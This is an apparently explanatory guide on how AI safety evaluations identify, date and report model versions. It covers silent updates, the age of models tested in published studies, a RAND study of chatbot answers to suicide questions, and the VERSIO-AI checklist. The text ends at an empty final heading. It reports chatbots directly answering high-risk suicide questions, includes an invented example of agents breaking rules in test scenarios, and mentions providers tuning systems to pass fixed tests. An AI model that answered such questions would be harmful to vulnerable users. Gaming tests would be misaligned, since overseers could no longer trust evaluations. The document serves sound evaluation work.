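KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* reports a dispute between OpenAI and Common Sense Media over a test of parental alerts. The researchers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI said the researchers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts", which takes about three hours. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than that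 and still received no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens this result but doesn't invalidate it. If only six accounts had been linked long enough, for example, six failures would be consistent with a system that sends an alert in up to 39% of such cases. That rate would be poor for an alert about suicide, but much better than never sending one. The objection doesn't affect the hotline figures, which don't depend on alerts.

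Alerts also seem to have become faster, which supports OpenAI's general claim that it has been improving the product. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that in November 2025 alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48, and sometimes never arrived. In the summer of 2026, before the teen launch, Common Sense Media received one alert after three hours and another after three days. After the launch it received two, both within an hour of testing on those topics. So few alerts are at best weak evidence of improvement.

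The comparison can't show that the new teen settings caused the changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models in September, during the second period, and some of them may have answered the later prompts. That doesn't matter to a parent who wants to know whether the product improved, but it does matter to anyone judging the teen settings. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped:

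effect of the teen settings ≈ (change on teen accounts) − (change on adult accounts).

For example, if hotline referrals had also fallen by 8 points on adult accounts, only 2 points of the 10-point fall would be due to the settings. Common Sense Media tested some accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and mainly to see whether ChatGPT would recognise the users as younger.

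OpenAI also changed the product in stages. It announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't launch them until 10 September. Common Sense Media received its only such alert on 11 September. An evaluator who finished testing on 9 September would have reported that the feature didn't work, when OpenAI had not yet launched it.

Comparisons over a longer period have a different weakness, which is that the assessment itself can change. In October 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk", and in 2026 it rated the product "Unacceptable Risk". The new rating also covers mental-health support, which the organisation had assessed separately in 2025 and already found unacceptable. The organisation had also expanded its tests, and it warns that the two assessments don't directly measure how the product changed.

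### Whether a name identifies the system being served

During one of these tests, in a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager to choose between two answers, with the message "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". A user can therefore receive answers from more than one version in the same conversation. An evaluator who records only "ChatGPT, September 2026" can't tell which version produced which answer.

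API users have more information, but two audits published in 2026 found that it still falls short. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. The researchers looked for a chain of custody, meaning a documented link from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers are using. A complete chain needs three things:

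- an exact version name for the model that the developer evaluated
- an identifier in the API that shows which version is answering
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead the developer to repeat the evaluation or limit its earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 companies provided all three.

The researchers also ran four small probes to show why the missing link matters. In one, they examined answers that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. In another, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which endpoint, or access point, served it. In a third, behaviour differed between languages within one deployment. In the fourth, they repeated a test over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation, and found that behaviour could change over time.

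These probes show that such differences exist, but not how common they are or how often they would change a safety ranking. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the model, a filter or the hosting software caused each difference, because no public information ties the system to one evaluated version. An outside evaluator has the same difficulty when a score changes but the name stays the same.

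Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that testing a model under fixed inputs isn't enough to establish how aligned it will be in use. Model tests are still useful. CCDH's API results are evidence about the model, even if they don't settle what ChatGPT would have answered.

### Silent updates

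A provider can also change a system without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but isn't publicly disclosed by the provider. A new system prompt, a stricter filter or different routing would count if it had a material effect.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and related matters. Some of the results are:

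| What the provider does | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents how to fix requests to a snapshot | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API answer to an evaluation of the system that gave it | 0 |

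Providers publish a lot of safety information but seldom connect it to a particular snapshot. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. These maximums are useful for caution because they show what the model could do at its worst, but they aren't comparable with a rival's score from one released version.

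The six providers that compare versions are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and AI21. Google, for example, reports how refusal rates and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such comparisons are the most direct public evidence for the second premise of the "since updated" reply, that the replacement behaves better. But they come from the developer's own tests, and a model that does well on those prompts may not do well on CCDH's. Abraham and Bucknall found no such comparisons for DeepSeek, Mistral or Cohere, so readers have even less evidence when one of those companies replaces a model.

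Change logs provide little of the missing information. Eight of the nine providers publish one, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a comparable consumer chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. OpenAI's reply to CCDH, as Landymore quotes it, mentions "an updated GPT-5 model" from early October but does not name a snapshot that CCDH could have tested in response.

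DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for 19 months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases. Evaluators who noted their test dates could use this documentation to work out which release they had tested.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the company hosting it. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may refuse more requests on Azure. Some hosts also quantise models, storing their weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can change the answers. Of seven hosts in the audit, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model. If a study runs one developer's model through that developer's own API and another's through a host, differences in the results may come partly from the hosting.

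Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, another host, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available under their codes, so an evaluator can check later that the files are identical. For closed models, the customer has to trust the name the API returns.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, not how often providers make silent updates. The score of zero on tracing an API answer means that outsiders can't verify the link, but every provider could still be serving exactly what it evaluated. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples on every question where all the providers scored zero, so those results are more reliable than they would be from a quick reading of the documentation.

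Outside tests could partly make up for the missing information, but six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through clauses about competing products. In July 2025, around the time of the joint exercise, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith tests in the public interest.

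Abraham and Bucknall also propose that regulators replace vague terms such as "material change" with three specific triggers. A large change in capability or refusals would require a new evaluation. A smaller measurable change in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require an entry in a public log. They suggest rotating the tests used to detect changes, or keeping some private, because providers could tune their systems to pass fixed tests.

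Evaluators can catch some changes without waiting for regulation. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that research papers relying on commercial APIs include a small set of repeated checks, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests. Running these checks at the start and end of a study would reveal a large change partway through, but could easily miss one that affects only a few kinds of request, such as the fall in hotline referrals on depression prompts.

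## Audits of how old the tested versions are in published research

Evaluators who record the exact version they tested can still publish results about a model that its developer has since replaced. Three audits from 2026 measure how far the models in published studies lag behind newer ones, mostly in fields outside safety research, such as medicine, education and law. The auditors measured the age or capability of the tested models but didn't repeat any tests, so they can't show that a particular conclusion would change with a newer model.

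### Distance from the best available model

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 records that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", 18,574 evaluated a named language model and met their other criteria. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. They also hand-coded a sample to check the model's output.

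Calendar age is a poor measure of how far behind a model is, because a developer can release a small model and a flagship on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks. Epoch uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between models are meaningful on this scale. For each paper, the audit calculates

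gap = ECI of the best model available at testing − ECI of the most capable model tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. About 17% of papers had no gap.

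Researchers moved to better models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available, so the gap between the two grew by about 4 points a year.

### The effect of missing testing dates

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a testing date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

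If the real delay between testing and publication was longer than the audit assumes, the audit compares the tested model with models that came out after the test. Suppose a team tested GPT-4o in June 2024 and published in June 2025. An audit that assumes a six-month delay would date the test to December 2024, by which time OpenAI had released o1. The gap would then include o1's lead over GPT-4o, although the team could not have tested o1.

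Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other assumed delays:

| Assumed delay from testing to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 scorable papers that gave a testing date, and at least a quarter of these papers had tested the best model available. Their median is close to the 3.83 points in the table's last row, so the typical delay may be nearer to a year than to six months. But papers that give a date may differ from the rest. In medicine, 28% of papers gave one, compared with 5% in coding, and researchers who record their testing dates may choose their models more carefully.

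The 3.52-point gap better reflects how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests, at least in papers with dates. The gap is larger by the day a paper is published, probably closer to the 14.84 points in the first row.

When a paper named only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 or an older model was the most capable model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of them explicitly named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. When they instead inferred the likely model from each paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

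### Age, tier and unreported settings

A tested model can be behind because it is old, because it comes from a cheaper tier, or both. Gringras and Salahshoor separate the two by looking for a better "sibling", meaning a model from the same family with a higher ECI. The developer must have released it within 90 days of the tested model and before the test. The gap then has two parts:

gap = (best available model − best sibling) + (best sibling − tested model).

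The gap between a tested model and the best model available at the time has two parts, temporal lag and tier lag. If a team tested GPT-4o mini in 2026, for example, the tier lag would be the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and the temporal lag would be the gap between GPT-4o and the best model of 2026. If the tested model had no better sibling, the whole gap counts as temporal lag.

The median tier lag was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers with a qualifying sibling. The calculation leaves out every paper without a better sibling, so it doesn't show that most researchers choose weak models. The median also depends heavily on which release dates and capability index are used. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates are exactly 90 days apart in Epoch's data. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, and using it lowers the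 median to 8.54 points. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

The third problem is unreported settings, which Gringras and Salahshoor don't convert into points. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models capable of reasoning reported whether reasoning was on. Among those on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether tools were available. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied. These settings can make a large difference in safety tests, as Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning showed.

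Reporting seems to be better in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in such journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the query date. In response to their own findings, they propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI.

### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. DeepSeek V4 Flash had missed about a quarter of such claims in the hand-coded sample, so Gringras and Salahshoor adjusted its count upwards. The estimate would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds that an abstract made such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

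If researchers test GPT-4o mini with reasoning off but conclude in the abstract that "AI fails at diagnosis", a doctor may apply the result to a much stronger model, even if the methods section describes the test accurately.

The audit found no evidence that critics of AI use especially old models. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones (95% interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger).

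### Why the average age rises by itself

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured model age in calendar time. They collected 11,628 records covering January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and searched the titles and abstracts for model names. They could calculate a lag for 5,775 records, measured from the latest release in the newest model family named to the study's publication.

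The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about 18 months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026. The measure can understate the lag because it matches a study that names GPT-4, for example, with the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers used the first one. Matching each study with the earliest release of the model families it names would roughly double the rate at which the lag grew.

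Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had kept studying the same model families in the same proportions. When a developer stops releasing models in a family, the family's newest release keeps getting older, so the average lag grows unless researchers switch to other families.

In a hypothetical example, half of all studies in 2023 use family X and half use family Y, and both have a lag of one quarter. X gets no further releases, while Y gets regular ones. Twelve quarters later, X has a lag of 13 quarters and Y still has a lag of one. If studies are still split evenly, the mean lag has risen from one quarter to seven. If only 25% of studies still use X, the mean lag has risen to four quarters, so the move to Y has prevented half of the increase.

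Bin Tareaf and colleagues made the same comparison with real data. They held each family's share of studies at its 2023 level and let the families age as they actually did. In this counterfactual, the mean lag grew by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The observed lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so

share of the rise prevented = 1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%.

The 95% interval runs from 50% to 65%. Researchers moved to newer families, but only a little over half as much as needed to keep the lag constant.

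The lag also differs widely between model families. The 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o-series. A typical medical study of Claude was therefore much less out of date than the 18-month average. Some of the studies that name only ChatGPT may also have tested a newer model than the one assumed in the audit, as in Gringras and Salahshoor's data.

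### Slow publication and old choices

A published study can use an old model because its researchers chose one or because the study took a long time to appear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in a study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review.

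This difference suggests that journal publication adds a lot of delay, but it can't show how much. Iacono selected the studies for variety, not at random, and no second person checked the selection. Researchers who publish in journals may also choose different models from those who post preprints. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested had been released about 15 to 24 months earlier.

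In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family when the study appeared. Researchers had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor in only three studies. They can add a newer version during revision, so a delay in publication need not leave readers with only old results.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the age of tested models depends more on which model researchers choose than on how long the research takes. In their data, the median randomised trial evaluated a model released seven quarters earlier, and the median preprint evaluated one released one quarter earlier. But 62% of the trials that named a model used a model family with no releases since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families with later releases, trials and preprints had nearly the same lag.

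That comparison includes only 22 trials, and slow research could produce the same pattern. Because the analysis groups trials by model family, a GPT-3.5 trial published in 2025 would count as a study of a discontinued family whether investigators chose the model in early 2023, when it was current, or in 2025. The analysis therefore doesn't rule out slow research as a major cause. Each trial's start date would show how old the model was when the investigators chose it.

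Cost and access may also keep researchers on old models. Gringras and Salahshoor consider both plausible but did not measure either.

All three audits rate each study by the newest or most capable model it includes, so a study with one current model looks up to date even if its models from other developers are two years old. The audits therefore don't measure how often researchers compare developers using versions of different ages. Evaluators also can't convert a gap in ECI points into a difference in safety, because newer and more capable models do better on some safety tests and worse on others.

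### A study of chatbots' answers about suicide

In August 2025 the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues. They tested whether chatbots' answers to questions about suicide matched clinicians' views of the risk. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, they ran the tests in October 2024. They asked each of three models 30 questions, 100 times per question, which produced 9,000 answers.

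Thirteen clinical experts sorted the questions into five levels of risk, from general statistics to the details of methods. The researchers then recorded whether each model answered directly or deflected, for instance by declining or giving a hotline number. None of the models answered the very-high-risk questions directly. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* gives the rates for the next level down:

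| Product | Version tested | Tier at the time of testing | Direct answers to high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | Small and cheap | 78% |
| Claude | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's most capable | 69% |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google's most capable | 20% |

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024. The model was about three months old when the researchers tested it and 13 months old when they published. Most of that age came from the ten months between testing and publication, not from choosing an outdated model.

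From the beginning, the study compared OpenAI's small model with the strongest models from Google and Anthropic, even though GPT-4o was already available. Its results therefore can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the developers and how much from the tiers. GPT-4o might have answered more or fewer of the high-risk questions directly than the small model did.

The ranking also depends on which questions are included. ChatGPT leads Claude by nine points on high-risk questions, and each model gave direct answers to only four of those questions. Across the whole set, HealthDay (2025) reports that Claude's odds of a direct answer were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Direct answers to low-risk questions can be helpful, so neither result is a simple safety ranking.

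The researchers accessed the models through cloud services. They used Microsoft's Azure for GPT-4o mini, so Azure's default content filters may have blocked some answers. They did not test the ChatGPT app's own safeguards.

Press reports differed in how much of this they included. The headline in 404 Media names only ChatGPT, but the article gives the exact versions, the month of testing and the cloud services. The Associated Press report by O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old into taking his own life*, names the products and companies but gives neither versions nor a testing date. It also quotes McBain's suggestion that Google might have "gone overboard" with its safeguards, without mentioning that this judgement was based on a model from the previous year.

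Journalists at Live Science asked newer versions some of the study's higher-risk questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash directly answered questions that Gemini had avoided in the study, and it also answered one very-high-risk question. Testing the old version may therefore have made Google look more cautious than it was by the time of publication. But Flash is a cheaper tier than Pro, and the journalists asked only a few questions and did not repeat them 100 times as the study did.

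OpenAI responded that GPT-5 gave fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than its predecessor. The journalists found that GPT-5 still answered high-risk questions directly and could answer a very-high-risk one, though it seemed less likely to give details. The free web version of ChatGPT, which needed no login, still identified itself as GPT-4. That is weak evidence of which model it ran, but if it was correct, results for older models still mattered to some users.

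Some of the study's findings may last longer than its percentages. Iacono argues that refusal rates and rankings can change with a single new release, while patterns of error may persist. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, found a similar pattern in four studies, including McBain's, in which chatbots handled the lowest and highest risks adequately but failed to judge the levels in between. The studies covered several versions, from an early ChatGPT to GPT-4o. To check whether the weakness persists, an evaluator could start by testing a current model on the intermediate-risk questions.

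## How to report the choice of versions

The researchers who studied chatbots' answers about suicide named the versions they tested, so readers can see that the models came from different tiers. Readers couldn't have known this if the paper had listed only "ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini". Full reporting shows readers where a comparison is uneven, though it doesn't make the comparison fair.

### What readers need to know about each model

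| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact identifier, and whether it is a snapshot or an alias | Which model answered, and whether it could have changed during testing |
| Release date | Whether the developers' versions come from the same period |
| First and last day of testing | Which newer versions existed, and where an alias pointed |
| Access route (the developer's API, a host or the consumer app) | Which filters and other additions may have affected the answers |
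| Tier, reasoning setting and system prompt | Whether the evaluators compared similar products in similar conditions |
| Selection rule, and the date the evaluators fixed it | Whether the results could have influenced the choice |
| Newer versions on sale at testing and at publication, and the reason for leaving them out | Whether the results still describe the developer's current models |

Only seven of the 40 studies that Iacono examined identified the model version by a dated snapshot or something equally precise. Evaluators who have to use an alias can save the model name that the API returns with each answer, which may reveal a switch to another version partway through a test.

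The selection rule needs a date because evaluators who choose versions after seeing the results can create a gap by accident. Suppose developers A and B each have three versions, and all six break a rule in 20% of runs. With 100 runs per version, chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of three such rates is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the true one, and the lowest is as far below it. An evaluator who reports A's worst version and B's best will therefore find an average gap of

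2 × 0.85 × 4 ≈ 7 points,

although the developers are equally safe. A rule such as "each company's newest flagship on general sale on 15 September", published on 1 September, prevents this. It also settles in advance what to do if a company releases a model in between.

The reason for leaving out a newer version matters too. If the developer released it after testing ended, the evaluators could not have included it. If they left it out because it cost too much, they may have put the developer at a disadvantage, particularly if they paid for its rivals' most expensive models.

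### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI for studies that test a named, off-the-shelf model on a practical task. They found that existing checklists for medical AI, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, don't cover the most common studies of this kind. Version 1.2, which they published for comment, has 13 items:

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 1. Exact version identifier<br>2. Provider and access method<br>3. Dates of access or evaluation |
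| Tier and comparators | 4. Tier within the family, and the reason for choosing it<br>5. Declared capability frame<br>6. Any comparator, with its type and version |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning on or off<br>8. Reasoning effort or budget<br>9. Tools and retrieval<br>10. Agent software and multi-turn structure<br>11. Prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and runs per question<br>13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

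The capability frame in item 5 is the range of models a paper claims to describe, such as the best available models or a particular tier. A paper that tested only gpt-5.4-mini would fail this item if it claimed to describe the frontier of AI.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. Meeting all three would take most authors about two sentences. The separate VERSIO-AI specification instead lists items 1 and 3 as the grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules.

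For a comparison of developers, the testing dates in item 3 seem as important as the other three items. Without them, readers can't tell which newer models the evaluators passed over. Item 4 should also count as essential. Gringras and Salahshoor leave it out because an exact identifier usually reveals the tier, but the identifier doesn't explain why the evaluators tested one company's small model against another's flagship.

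Evaluators could complete all 13 items for every model and still compare one company's newest version with another's from two years earlier. A comparison of developers therefore also needs:

- one selection rule for all the developers, with its date and any exceptions
- the release date of each version and a list of the newer ones available
- results for at least one other version from each developer.

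Gringras and Salahshoor wrote the checklist for capability tests, so safety tests need some further details. Safeguards don't appear in any of the item titles, so evaluators should also report whether filters were on. They should name any version they used to develop their prompts and report how often each version mentioned that it was being tested.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results.

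In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on this draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to record "the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings". A commit hash identifies the exact state of the test software. Evaluators should also give each edition of a test its own version number to help readers avoid comparing scores from different editions.

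The document recommends reporting the reasoning effort with the results and stating whether safeguards were on or off and why. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. Before a full run, evaluators should check a few results against published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This is harder for a new safety test, which may have no published scores.

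The International Network says evaluators should grade every model by the same criteria, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to find out the most it can do. Evaluators comparing developers could reasonably use either identical settings or each model's best settings, as long as they apply the same approach to every developer and report which one they used.

The guidance has no rule for choosing which versions should represent a developer. It also doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. These make up most of a safety comparison, so evaluators can follow the guidance closely and still publish a misleading verdict about a company.

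The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, among other things. Anyone reproducing a test would presumably need to know which model version to run.

NIST is also preparing templates that developers could use to document their models publicly. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* gives 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments. NIST plans to submit the result to the private-sector process for voluntary standards. Consistent documentation could make it easier for evaluators to look up a model's identifier and release date, but only if its developer adopts the templates.

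### Checking whether the result depends on the versions

A sensitivity analysis repeats a comparison with other reasonable versions to see whether the conclusion holds. Evaluators first list every version from each developer that fits the question, with release dates, and note any they can't test. They then run at least two versions per developer on the same scenarios, in the same period and with the same grader.

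Suppose evaluators compare models from three fictional companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. They run each company's newest flagship and its predecessor once on each of 400 scenarios that tempt an agent to break a rule.

| Version | Release date | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 4 | 10 March 2026 | 24% |
| Alder 5 | 20 August 2026 | 14% |
| Birch 2 | 5 February 2026 | 18% |
| Birch 3 | 14 July 2026 | 16% |
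| Cedar 7 | 21 April 2026 | 39% |
| Cedar 8 | 8 September 2026 | 33% |

Next, the evaluators recalculate the gaps and the ranking for each reasonable combination of versions. Picking one version per company gives eight combinations, but in four of them the three versions were never the newest flagships at the same time. The table shows the other four, with gaps in percentage points and approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

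| Period | Newest flagships | Alder minus Birch | Cedar minus next worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April to 13 July | Alder 4, Birch 2, Cedar 7 | +6 (0 to 12) | +15 (9 to 21) |
| 14 July to 19 August | Alder 4, Birch 3, Cedar 7 | +8 (2 to 14) | +15 (9 to 21) |
| 20 August to 7 September | Alder 5, Birch 3, Cedar 7 | −2 (−7 to +3) | +23 (17 to 29) |
| From 8 September | Alder 5, Birch 3, Cedar 8 | −2 (−7 to +3) | +17 (11 to 23) |

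The last step is to report the range of each gap and say which findings hold regardless of the versions compared. Cedar has the highest rate in every row, by 15 to 23 points. Even in the four excluded combinations, it is at least 9 points worse than either rival. The order of Alder and Birch depends on the versions. Alder was worse until it released Alder 5, and the current gap of 2 points could easily be chance.

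The evaluators shouldn't treat the four rows as four separate confirmations, because the rows reuse the same six scores. If Cedar's models did badly because the grader misread their answers, every row would contain the same error.

Evaluators can compare many combinations of versions by testing relatively few models. Five developers with three versions each would give 243 combinations but only 15 models to test. If it isn't clear which model is a company's flagship, as with Google's Pro and Flash models in mid-2026, evaluators can run the analysis once with each.

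Better statistical methods can make the intervals more accurate. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty. It found that the mixed models often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, no statistical method can provide results for untested versions.

### How long a claim stays current

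Iacono argues that researchers should update individual claims instead of whole papers, because some claims go out of date much faster than others. He calls this property *claim currency*, meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models or the systems around them have changed. The examples in the table apply his four types to safety research:

| Type of claim | Example | When it may go out of date | Minimum action |
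|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | "Alder's model is safer than Birch's" | After a major new version | Date the claim, list newer models, and re-test if the conclusion might change |
| Behaviour of a product in use | "ChatGPT gives teenagers a crisis hotline" | After a change to the product, its rules or its routing | Report the full configuration and name the changes that will prompt a review |
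| Pattern of errors | "Chatbots misjudge intermediate suicide risk" | Varies, since a pattern may outlast a score | Re-test typical failures |
| Effect on people or institutions | "Teenagers trust a chatbot's advice" | Often more slowly | Consider whether the effect depends on the model's abilities or design |

A result stays true if it names the snapshot tested and the date of the test. For example, "Cedar 8 broke the rule in 33% of runs in September 2026" will still be true when Cedar 12 is on sale, but "Cedar's AI breaks the rules a third of the time" may be false within a month.

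Iacono recommends six practices. Researchers should state which type of claim they are making, publish the details of the model and its settings, and add a note about newer models when a journal accepts the paper. For important claims that are likely to change, they should choose a small set of cases in advance to run on a successor model. They should publish any update as a separate dated version and leave the original analysis intact. They should also give dates when stating their results and say what will prompt the next review, such as a major release.

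The small re-test, which Iacono calls a sentinel bridge, is the most useful of these ideas for safety comparisons. However, a re-test of 40 runs would miss most ordinary changes in safety, though it could reveal a large drop. If a model breaks a rule in 16% of those runs, the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 27%.

The choice of cases can also bias the result. Iacono suggests including difficult cases and important failures, but cases chosen because the old version failed on them would favour the new one. Drawing cases at random avoids this problem, and evaluators can add a set of severe failures if they report it separately. Iacono presents the framework as an untested proposal and says researchers still need to check whether small re-tests predict the results of full ones.

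### Wording the conclusion

In the invented study, Cedar 8's score supports a claim about that version on this test. The sensitivity analysis supports a broader claim, that Cedar's two most recent flagships broke the rule more often than Alder's and Birch's. It doesn't show that Cedar is worse at alignment, because the other companies may have better filters. It also doesn't cover Cedar's cheaper models.

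A model disclosure paragraph for the study might read:

> Between 15 and 26 September 2026, the evaluators tested the newest flagship that each company had on general sale on 15 September: alder-5-2026-08-20, birch-3-2026-07-14 and cedar-8-2026-09-08. For the sensitivity analysis, they also tested the predecessors: alder-4-2026-03-10, birch-2-2026-02-05 and cedar-7-2026-04-21. All six are snapshots, with the release date in the identifier. The evaluators published the selection rule on 1 September, before any testing. It excluded Alder 5 Mini, a small model released on 2 September. They used each company's own API with its default filters on, medium reasoning effort and one system prompt, which appears in the appendix. Birch released Birch 4 on 3 November. On 10 November, the evaluators ran Birch 3 and Birch 4 on 100 scenarios drawn at random in September. Birch 3 broke the rule under test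 in 17 runs and Birch 4 in 15, which is compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to an 8-point rise. The companies had released no other flagships by publication on 4 December. The evaluators will repeat the 100 scenarios when any of the companies releases a new flagship, or by 1 June 2027.

"Alder makes the safest AI, study finds" would be a poor headline for this study. The study found no clear difference between Alder 5 and Birch 3, and Birch did better among the older versions. The headline also treats one test of rule-breaking as a measure of safety in general, and it has no date.

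A better headline would be "Cedar 8 broke rules twice as often as Alder 5 and Birch 3 in September tests", because that finding held up in the sensitivity analysis. The first paragraph of the article could mention that Birch has released a newer model and that a small re-test found no clear change.

Any chart should include the same details, because people share charts without the article. If later tests change the result, the evaluators should add the new scores with their dates and keep the September scores. Readers could then see whether a company improved, and anyone who cited the original figures could still find them.

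### Practical objections

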